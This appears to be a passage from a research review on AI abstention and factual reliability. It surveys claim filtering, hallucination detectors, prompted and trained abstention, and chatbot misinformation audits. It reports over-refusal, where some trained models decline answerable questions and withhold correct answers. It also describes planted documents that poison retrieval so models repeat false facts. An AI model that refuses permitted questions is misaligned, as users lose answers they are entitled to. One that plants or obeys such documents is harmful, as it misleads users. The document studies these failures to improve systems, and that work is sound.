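An empty response contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports how often a current model, GPT-6 Luna, gave empty responses when it could run up to three searches per question. The table shows the Natural Questions results, converted to approximate numbers of responses per 1,000 questions.

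| Target (1 − α) | Not empty | Fully supported | With an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 653 | 347 |
| 80% | 793 | 619 | 174 |
| 90% | 514 | 434 | 79 |
| 95% | 172 | 154 | 19 |

At the 95% target, about 98% of responses pass, but most of those are empty. Of the non-empty responses, 89% are fully supported.

Moderate filtering seems worthwhile here. Compared with no filter, the 80% target removes 173 faulty responses and loses only 34 good ones. Raising the target from 80% to 95% removes another 155 faulty responses but loses 465 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a faulty response does at least three times as much harm as a good one does good. Even this comparison overstates the value of the stricter filter, because the responses that remain are often shorter than before.

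The 95% target probably looks worse than it needs to because Rehman and Yeh used only 30 calibration questions at a time. At 95%, the rule selects the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one unsupported claim with a very high score can cause the filter to delete every claim in most of the other responses. The filter deleted less on two other datasets, where 36% and 51% of responses kept at least one claim at this target. GPT-6 Luna itself judged which claims were supported, so the labels may contain errors.

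### Why conflicting sources strain the guarantee

Misinformation can make the calibration questions unrepresentative of the new ones. In the earlier example, a system that got 30% of conflicted questions wrong met its 5% limit because only one question in ten had conflicting sources. If a false story spreads and the share rises to three in ten, the overall error rate becomes 10.4% at the same threshold. The original calculation was correct, but for a different mix of questions. Someone who plants documents can also aim them at the questions where the system is most easily fooled.

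Chen and colleagues tested how well claim removal works under such changes. They first set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from other models. The share of fully factual responses could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Next, they replaced some of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. The more claims they replaced, the further this share fell below the target.

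Adding enough false claims to the calibration data let the system meet its target again, but many more responses then came out empty. With too few false claims, the system still missed the target. A developer would therefore have to estimate how much misinformation to expect, and a high estimate would cause the system to leave out more answers.

Planted documents are probably a worse problem than this test suggests. Chen and colleagues assumed that the reference text was correct, so a verifier could in principle catch false claims by comparing them with it. But a planted document supports the false claim. Rehman and Yeh's scoring method, for example, gives each claim the score from its single best-matching passage, so one page that gives 1998 as Jordan's birth year is enough for a high score, even if every other page gives 1963.

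### When samples agree because they share a document

Agreement among samples is also weak protection, because the model bases every sample on the same documents. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 15 answers per question without documents, with a correct passage, and with a misleading one.

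With misleading passages, the models often gave wrong answers in nearly all 15 samples. An agreement score would rate these answers as highly reliable, even though the samples had only repeated one false passage. The researchers also examined questions that a model had mostly answered correctly from memory but got wrong after reading the passage. Uncertainty should have risen on these questions, but it fell according to the researchers' token-based measure. The prompt told the models to answer from the documents, as in Han and colleagues' study, but many retrieval products use similar instructions.

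Agreement among a model's sampled answers can also miss errors when the model has no documents to read. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied between samples but 0.46 at detecting errors that the model repeated in all 15 samples. The 2026 paper also found that a model's errors become more consistent when it reasons before answering, so agreement may become less informative as more systems use reasoning.

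Zhou and colleagues had some success with classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, their main version scored 0.73 to 0.76 at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones, while token probability scored 0.55 to 0.60. That comparison didn't use misleading passages, so it is only indirect evidence that the classifiers would catch a false document.

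A system could instead remove one document at a time and ask again. If the answer 1998 disappears when a particular page is removed, it depends entirely on that page. But the professor's 1956 may also depend on a single page, and this test would then treat both years as equally doubtful.

### Reasoning and very low false-positive rates

Hallucination detectors are verifiers that flag answers the documents don't support. Letting them reason first would seem likely to help, and Chegini and colleagues found that it does raise their overall accuracy. However, it made them worse when they could wrongly flag at most 1% of supported answers. (The study calls these wrongly flagged answers false positives. For a question-answering system that withholds flagged answers, they are false negatives.)

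The detectors judged answers from six datasets that include supporting documents. The last two columns show the share of unsupported answers that each detector caught under the 1% limit.

| Detector | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Caught, reasoning | Caught, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
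| QwQ-32B | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Reasoning pushes the detector's scores towards 0 or 1, even when the detector is wrong. In one example from the related task of flagging unsafe text, the estimated probability that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. A strict threshold can't separate such mistakes from correct flags. Reasoning did help in some cases, such as questions about Covid-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked best overall, catching 58.0% of unsupported answers across the six datasets with an accuracy of 86.0%.

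Whether a 1% limit makes sense depends on how harmful an unsupported answer is compared with withholding a good one. At its ordinary setting, Lynx-8B with reasoning catches 82.9% of unsupported answers but wrongly flags 17.3% of supported ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported. This setting would stop 83 of them and withhold 156 good answers, while the version without reasoning, under the 1% limit, would stop about 46 and withhold 9. The version without reasoning is better only if *L* is below about 4. If 300 of the 1,000 answers were unsupported, that threshold would fall to about 1. Turning reasoning off therefore makes most sense when errors are rare or fairly harmless, which is also when there is least reason to withhold doubtful answers.

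## Instructing and training models to abstain

A developer can let the model decide when to abstain instead of setting a threshold in separate software. This can be done by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt or by training the model to abstain. Both methods can change how often a model abstains, sometimes drastically. It is much harder to make the model abstain on the right questions, or as often as the penalty for an error warrants.

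### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the prompt makes clear how wrong answers and abstentions are scored. For *L* = 3, the prompt can state that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Under a closed rubric, the model has to infer the scoring.

Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to keep their scores above zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

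The study also tested a consistency check. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The table shows the average points per question at *L* = 1, with and without the check.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Check only | Check and stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
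| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model and takes almost no effort. But the check alone did about as well for two models and clearly better for the other two, even though the models didn't know the penalty. The published scores also imply that, at *L* = 3, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about 0.34 points per question with the check alone, whereas it scored below zero with the stated penalty alone. With the check alone, GPT-5 would have scored about zero, and the other two models would still have scored below zero.

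The check requires three model calls and removes some right answers. When the prompt didn't state a penalty, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% while removing about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. For GPT-5, it removed 7 right answers and about 30 wrong ones.

Models respond much more strongly to an instruction never to abstain. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions. When told to always make its best guess, it abstained on only 1.5%. The share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini was therefore already abstaining mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly, without being told how errors would be penalized.

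### Whether models follow the stated threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be following the rule or just reacting to the mention of abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these explanations using 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from different stages of training. Each prompt stated a correctness threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and some also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain".

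At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained, including some larger models that Moon tested separately.

| Model | No added line, *t* = 0.5 | No added line, *t* = 0.9 | Added line, *t* = 0.5 | Added line, *t* = 0.9 |
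|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| Phi-4 | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

An abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise, but the rates for Qwen3-14B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 had plenty and hardly moved either. Without the line, the 12 versions on average abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule requires. On about 40% of questions, one version abstained at some threshold but answered at a higher one. A model that followed the rule would not do this unless the stated threshold changed its beliefs about the answer.

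Other changes in wording also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction that permitted abstention without setting a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

The added line also suppressed many right answers. At a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions, but when forced to guess, it answered about 155 of those 483 (32%) correctly. If the model's estimates had been good enough to identify some of these right answers, it should have given those.

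A model might fail to follow the rule because it lacks an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon therefore supplied that probability. The prompt included the model's own answer, a stated probability that it was correct, and a question about whether to give it. If the stated probability was 70%, for example, a model following the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some of them weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, which may partly explain the low score.

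Qwen3-14B did better at this task, scoring 0.46, and Phi-4 scored 0.31. Yet raising the threshold barely changed how often either model abstained in the ordinary test. They could partly apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt but didn't apply one to their own uncertainty.

Moon also tried an external threshold, asking the model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct and recalibrating the probability of "yes" on labelled questions. At *t* = 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the models with the added line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. At *L* = 1, the penalty that matches this threshold, the external method scored about 0.18 points per question and the models with the added line about 0.05. At *t* = 0.75, the two methods did not clearly differ.

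That comparison used labelled questions from the same datasets as the test. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the external method answered too often. At *t* = 0.75 it answered 29% of the questions, scored worse than it would have by never answering, and got about 0.28 points per question less than the added line did at *L* = 3. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it answered too rarely but still beat the added line at *t* = 0.5. An external threshold responds reliably to the penalty, but it can still be too low or too high for a new kind of question.

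Moon's models are much smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, which did abstain more at higher thresholds, so larger models probably follow such rules better. But a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is accounting for the consequences of errors, because one line about the reply format can produce the same rate.

### Adding confidence and principles to the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to help the model decide better when to abstain by giving it more than a scoring rule. They prompt it to state its confidence, tell it the payoffs, and list five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is better than abstaining only if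 *p* is above 0.7.

The researchers asked the model for a best guess after every abstention to measure how many right answers it had withheld. The table shows results on PopQA for I-CALM and for a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Coverage, plain instruction | Wrong among answers, plain instruction | Coverage, I-CALM | Wrong among answers, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
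| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 22.0% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.4% | 32.5% | 70.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 12.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Without any instruction to abstain, the three models answered nearly every question, and 44% to 68% of their answers were wrong. I-CALM reduced this share for all three. The plain instruction's worst failure was that it made Llama 3 8B decline almost every question, which I-CALM avoided. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini still gave 81% of the answers it would have got right and withheld 64% of those it would have got wrong.

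Under the prompt's scoring, however, all three models answered too often. Their answers were right 64.5%, 67.8% and 48.5% of the time, below the 70% at which answering scores as well as abstaining. GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34 points per question and would have scored 0.40 by always abstaining. With the plain instruction, it would have scored about 0.45, because it gave fewer but more accurate answers.

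When the researchers removed the payoffs from the prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from 56% to 76%. Removing the principles instead raised it to 68%. Both changes led to more errors among the answers. Removing the request for a confidence estimate cut coverage to 25%. Asking for this estimate seems to stop the model from abstaining on everything that sounds risky.

The size of the penalty had almost no effect. In a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the loss for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. This should have raised the threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but the share of given answers that were wrong rose from 41.8% to 42.5%. The reward for abstaining mattered more. This finding seems to conflict with Moon's results, where the stated threshold was itself the reward for abstaining, but Moon suggests that models respond much more to whether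 abstaining earns a reward than to how large the reward is.

A simpler alternative is to apply an external threshold to the model's stated confidence and withhold answers that fall below it. At the same coverage, this method's error rate was lower than I-CALM's for GPT-5 mini (32.3%), slightly higher for Gemini (33.0%) and higher for Llama (57.1%). I-CALM is therefore most useful where the model's stated confidence is unreliable.

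None of these tests supplied documents. Prompts have a further weakness when the model retrieves documents. Setiawan found with GRAB-RAG that a model told to abstain when it lacks information will still answer from a false document.

### Fine-tuning on examples of abstention

Training on examples can also teach a model to abstain, so that the behaviour doesn't depend on the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes how R-Tuning, a well-known early method, builds training examples around the apparent limits of a model's knowledge to teach the model to express uncertainty beyond them. The examples have to be chosen for each model, because a question that one model should decline may be easy for another.

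This approach can sharply reduce correct answers when the system also has documents. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used R-Tuning as a comparison method on several sets of conflicting evidence. On ConflictBank, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.4% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, 23.5% from memory alone, and 2.3% after R-Tuning. The measure doesn't separate abstentions from wrong answers, but the model most likely declined questions it could have answered from the document. R-Tuning scored 72.5% on TriviaQA, so the harm depends heavily on the questions.

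Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow a threshold given in the prompt, using 2,276 questions. For each question, the system estimated how likely the model's answer was to be right. The training example gave the answer if this estimate was above the threshold and an abstention otherwise. The examples that allowed abstention used only thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%. Adding an instruction to keep the reply to a few words raised the share answered at 0.75 to more than 93%, so the model's abstention depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

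A second version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It scored higher than it would have by never answering at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds not used in its training, but not at 0.75. Telling it to be brief still made it answer 93% of questions. Training on two thresholds worked better for Qwen2.5 7B, which gained 0.088 points per question at 0.75, compared with a loss of 0.054 before training. The method can work, but a developer would need to test it on thresholds and prompts that the training didn't include.

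### Separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining never earns more than guessing. Terven and colleagues instead used a reward of 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are the usual 1, −*L* and 0 multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the threshold for answering is still *t*.

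They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions without documents. In most versions, the model wrote eight responses to each question, and training compared each response's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose *t* is 0.75 and the model gives two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The seven answers earn an average of 2/7 − 0.75, or about −0.46. Abstaining earns 0, which is higher, so training makes it more likely. If *t* were 0.2, the answers would earn about 0.09 on average, and abstention would become less likely.

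The comparison doesn't work if all eight responses are answers, because changing *t* then shifts every reward by the same amount, and the shift cancels out when training compares the rewards. The model still learns to prefer right answers to wrong ones, but it learns nothing about the penalty.

The opposite problem is that the model learns to abstain on every question, which Moon notes in earlier work on reinforcement learning. Before training, Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of the test questions and was right on 57.1% of those, below every threshold used in training. Under this reward, abstaining on everything would raise its average score from −0.14 to 0, and is probably easier to learn than working out which answers are right. Once all eight responses to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal, so comparing them no longer pushes the model towards answering.

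Terven and colleagues' models became much more cautious but didn't collapse. The table shows average results per 1,000 TriviaQA questions at two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 453 | 341 | 206 | −0.141 |
| Trained, penalty matches prompt | 215 | 61 | 724 | +0.009 |
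| Trained, fixed penalty | 319 | 144 | 537 | −0.027 |
| Original model, external confidence filter | 156 | 46 | 798 | +0.024 |
| Original model, learned selector | 264 | 45 | 691 | +0.043 |

Training with a penalty that matched the prompt removed 280 wrong answers but also 238 right ones. At these thresholds, that is a large improvement on the original model, but it only gives the system the same score as one that never answers. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 points higher per question when trained with a penalty for wrong answers than when trained with a reward of 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions, which suggests that having a penalty at all matters a great deal.

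But matching the penalty to the prompt didn't clearly teach the model to follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.03 percentage points in the model trained this way and by 2.23 points in the one trained with a fixed penalty. The difference in their average scores was also inconsistent across three training runs. As in Moon's experiments, the models became more cautious but not much more responsive to the penalty for an error.

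The learned selector is a copy of the model, trained separately to judge whether an answer is correct. It learned from 8,000 of the original model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and the system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated score was above the threshold. The selector allowed 108 more right answers than a filter based on the original model's own judgement, with about the same number of wrong ones. Training it three times took under two hours, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours.

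The selector was trained only on TriviaQA and was less useful on Natural Questions. It answered 9.5% of those questions, 43% of its answers were wrong, and its average score was below zero. The reinforcement learning models also scored below zero on Natural Questions. Both approaches therefore had the same difficulty with unfamiliar questions as Moon's external threshold.

These results don't rule out reinforcement learning as a way to teach abstention. The runs were short, with 504 questions each, and used a single model. Moon also points to a 2025 study in which models, each trained for one fixed penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. A developer who knows the right penalty for a product may not need a model that adapts to every possible penalty.

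Training can also target the quality of the reasoning instead of the decision to abstain. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two attempts at the same mathematics problem had the more trustworthy reasoning. They then trained the models on mathematics in the ordinary way, with no reward for abstaining. Compared with the ordinary training alone, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 5.6 points in F1 for abstaining on unanswerable questions. In their comparison, reinforcement learning with rewards for abstaining mainly helped when the prompt also told the model to abstain.

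### Training models to weigh conflicting documents

A model that has learned to judge its own knowledge may still be poor at judging documents. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models to write out an assessment of the documents before answering. The assessment, which they call a trace, has a fixed order:

1. The model labels each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one, or irrelevant, and notes its key fact and the type of source.
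2. It decides why the documents differ, using the five categories from Cattan and colleagues, such as outdated information or misinformation.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or declines because the evidence is insufficient.

Language models produced the labels for 943 training and validation examples, and people reviewed the conflict categories. The test set has 736 other questions, including 128 whose documents can't support an answer. The researchers also trained two models on the final answers alone to test whether the written assessment made a difference. The table shows how often these models declined to answer when given a 40-word prompt.

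| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers only | 93.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Traces and answers | 99.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answers only | 83.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Traces and answers | 89.8% | 3.0% |

Training on answers alone produced most of the increase in abstention. Adding the traces prevented about two-thirds of the mistaken refusals and led the model to decline more of the unanswerable questions. Training with traces also worked better than giving detailed instructions. With a prompt of almost 2,000 words, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B declined 63.3% of the unanswerable questions, but also 29.5% of the answerable questions in the web-search part of the test.

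Across all four trained models and three prompts, the models declined between 2.8% and 8.9% of the answerable questions. On average, 12–20% of the documents for these questions fully supported an answer, compared with 41–43% for the questions that the models answered. Declining questions with less support is often sensible, but such a model is most likely to withhold a correct answer that has a single good source, like the professor's 1956.

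The traces also make responses slower and more expensive. With them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B produced output about ten times as long as they did when trained on answers alone.

The improvement is mainly in handling missing evidence. The unanswerable questions come with documents that lack the information needed, and only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples involve misinformation. On questions with a single right answer, the trained models answered correctly more often than the untrained ones in only 7 of 12 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore taught models to recognise when documents are insufficient, but it's unclear whether they also taught them to choose the true answer when one document is false. Some of the training examples came from the same collection as the unanswerable test questions, so the models may have learned to recognise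 that collection's style.

### Comparing an answer from memory with one from the documents

Zhu and colleagues addressed false documents more directly. Their method, SABER, gets one answer from the model's memory and another from the document, and estimates separately whether each is right. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small predictors on its internal activity:

1. The model reads the question alone, and the system records its internal activity as a sign of how much it knows about the subject.
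2. The model reasons its way to an answer three times from memory and three times from the document.
3. It reviews each piece of reasoning, and the system records its internal activity again.
4. One predictor estimates the probability that the answer from memory is right, and the other does the same for the answer from the document.
5. The system gives the answer with the higher probability, or abstains if both are below 0.5.

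GRAB-RAG's memory checks abstained when the model's memory and the document conflicted. SABER can instead keep the document's answer if the model's memory seems unreliable, or the answer from memory if the document seems wrong. For example, if a page gives 1998 as the basketball player's birth year, a model that has the correct year, 1963, in memory can still give it.

The table compares SABER with ordinary retrieval in which the prompt allows the model to say "I don't know". The figures are per 1,000 questions.

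| Model | Right, ordinary retrieval | Wrong, ordinary retrieval | Right, SABER | Wrong, SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 464 | 265 | 545 | 105 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 491 | 380 | 510 | 75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 437 | 357 | 485 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 429 | 366 | 498 | 102 |

SABER answered fewer questions (58.5% to 65.0%, compared with 72.9% to 87.1%) but gave more right answers, so in this case precision rose without a loss of recall. The additional right answers come from choosing better between memory and the document, since abstaining alone can't add any. Between 12.9% and 17.2% of SABER's answers were wrong. At those error rates, answering is worthwhile for all four models at *L* = 3, but not at *L* = 9 unless the developer raises the threshold.

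SABER was also much better than ordinary retrieval at resisting misleading documents. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B was right from memory and wrong from the document, ordinary retrieval gave the right answer in 2% to 18% of cases, depending on the dataset. When SABER had to answer every question, it gave the right answer in 65% to 99% of these cases. It still made the opposite mistake fairly often on two datasets. When only the document led to the right answer, SABER rejected the document in 33% of cases on TriviaQA and 27% on Natural Questions.

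SABER requires six pieces of reasoning and six reviews for every question, and access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services generally don't provide. Its predictors also learned from the same five datasets that supplied the test questions. Some of those datasets contain artificially altered documents, so the predictors may have partly learned to recognise the alterations. A developer would need to test the predictors on false pages from other sources before relying on them. This matters more because Moon's threshold and Terven and colleagues' selector both did worse on a new dataset.

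## Correcting the claim or reporting the disagreement instead of staying silent

The thresholds and training methods described so far mostly let a system either answer or abstain. When sources conflict, it has at least four other options, each of which suits some conflicts and does harm in others. With the three documents about Michael Jordan, it could say that the basketball player was born in 1963 and that the page giving 1998 is wrong. It could report both years and name the page behind each. It could ask whether the user means the basketball player or the professor, or it could search for a better source.

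| Response | Where it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the false claim | Misinformation and outdated facts | The system "corrects" something true |
| Present the competing answers with their sources | Real disputes among experts or commentators | A fabrication gets equal standing with a well-supported fact |
| Ask what the user meant | Ambiguous questions | The system mistakes a false answer for a second meaning |
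| Search further | Old or thin evidence | The search turns up more copies of the false claim, or never stops |

### Matching the response to the type of conflict

Under the scheme by Cattan and colleagues, a system never abstains, even when one page contains misinformation. Of their 458 queries, 297 had conflicting search results. In 115 cases the answers were complementary, in 115 they reflected differing opinions or research findings, in 62 some pages were out of date, and in 5 there was misinformation. A system that abstained on every conflict would have declined 65% of the queries, although it could have reported something useful for all of them. The queries came from datasets prone to conflict, so the share would be lower in ordinary use. Abstaining on every conflict would also let anyone stop the system from answering questions on a subject by publishing a contradiction.

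Choosing the right response means noticing fairly subtle differences in how sources conflict. Pages that disagree about whether public transport is faster than driving in cities can all be right, because the answer depends on the city. Pages about whether unlimited vacation time benefits employees make incompatible arguments. To tell such cases apart, Cattan and colleagues ask whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. Two annotators with linguistic training independently applied this test to each query and then discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

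Reporting a disagreement that doesn't exist is also a mistake. In a search for when the Titanic set sail, one result gave April 10, 1912, and another said the ship dropped anchor in Queenstown on April 11. The second result describes a later stop, so a response saying that sources disagree about the departure date would make a settled fact look doubtful.

Telling models to reason about the type of conflict before answering substantially improved their responses, though they still often chose the wrong kind. When the system is unsure of the type of conflict, explaining why the answers differ is probably safest. For example, "The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor in 1956" is useful whether the system classifies the conflict as an ambiguity or a dispute.

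### How often public assistants correct false claims

Public chatbots now correct many false claims. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims. NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

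The chatbots debunked the narrative in about three-quarters of their 180 responses and failed to challenge it in 12 (7%). They presumably challenged it only in part in the remaining 18% or so. Of the 120 first pages of search results, 18 (15%) failed. NPR counted a page as a failure only if all its relevant links gave false information, so a page with several false links and one true one would pass. The chatbots may therefore have outperformed search by more than these figures show.

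The search engines also produced 62 AI summaries. Most debunked the narrative, but the summaries as a whole failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Microsoft, which owns Bing, said that its AI responses are grounded in search results. This may be part of the problem, since a summary that sticks closely to the results will repeat a false claim when the results do.

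Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the responses counted as failures still gave useful context and links. The first objection is a good reason not to treat 7% or 15% as the failure rate for everyday questions, but it matters less for deciding how a system should respond to a question about a false story.

A more serious limitation is that all 30 narratives were false. A chatbot that contradicted every narrative would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't measure how often chatbots wrongly dismiss true reports. That error could do as much harm as repeating propaganda, for example if a chatbot told people that a real attack never happened.

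A correction can also contain errors. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Abu-Fadel also cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis that found the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews didn't support about 11% of the factual claims beside them.

### Whether a published fact-check is enough

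A chatbot can correct a claim more easily if someone has already checked it. Abu-Fadel describes work in which Morgan Wack and other researchers tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may tend to choose claims that are easier to disprove, which could explain part of the difference.

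AI models may fail to find or use a correction even when one has been published. Full Fact (2026), the British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal disputes. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the subject. These results don't show how often models fail in this way.

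Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources chatbots cited when checking political claims were generally credible, yet the chatbots still struggled with the task. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in finding the relevant article and reading it correctly. The claims all came from one fact-checking organisation, PolitiFact. Most were old, so breaking news may be harder.

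### How chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard's earlier audits show a large change in how often chatbots abstain. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts responses into three categories. A debunk refutes the false claim. A non-response neither repeats nor refutes it, for example by saying that the chatbot can't answer. A response counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution.

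Each monthly audit uses ten false claims that are spreading online at the time. Analysts ask about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumes it is true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation, so each chatbot receives 30 prompts.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports a separate NewsGuard audit of Russian narratives, done before the monthly series. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* covers the first monthly audit. The June 2025 figures come from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and the July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The August figures come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which compares them with those from August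 2024.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian narratives, mid-2024 | 32% | 25% | 43% |
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots declined between a quarter and a third of the prompts in 2024 and none in August 2025. It's less clear whether their answers got worse. NewsGuard's headline finding is that the share of responses repeating false claims nearly doubled, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But from July 2024 to July 2025, that share fell from 30% to 20%, while the share of corrections rose from 41% to 75%. NewsGuard tests only ten claims a month, so one unusually convincing falsehood can change a month's result by up to ten percentage points.

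Whether abstaining less helped also depends on which months are compared. With the usual scoring, where repeating the claim loses *L* points, the August 2024 chatbots averaged 0.51 − 0.18*L* points per prompt and the August 2025 ones averaged 0.65 − 0.35*L*. The older, more cautious chatbots did better if *L* was above about 0.8. On the July figures, the newer ones did better whatever the penalty. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a broader fail rate, which counts declining as a failure and fell from 49% to 35% between the two Augusts.

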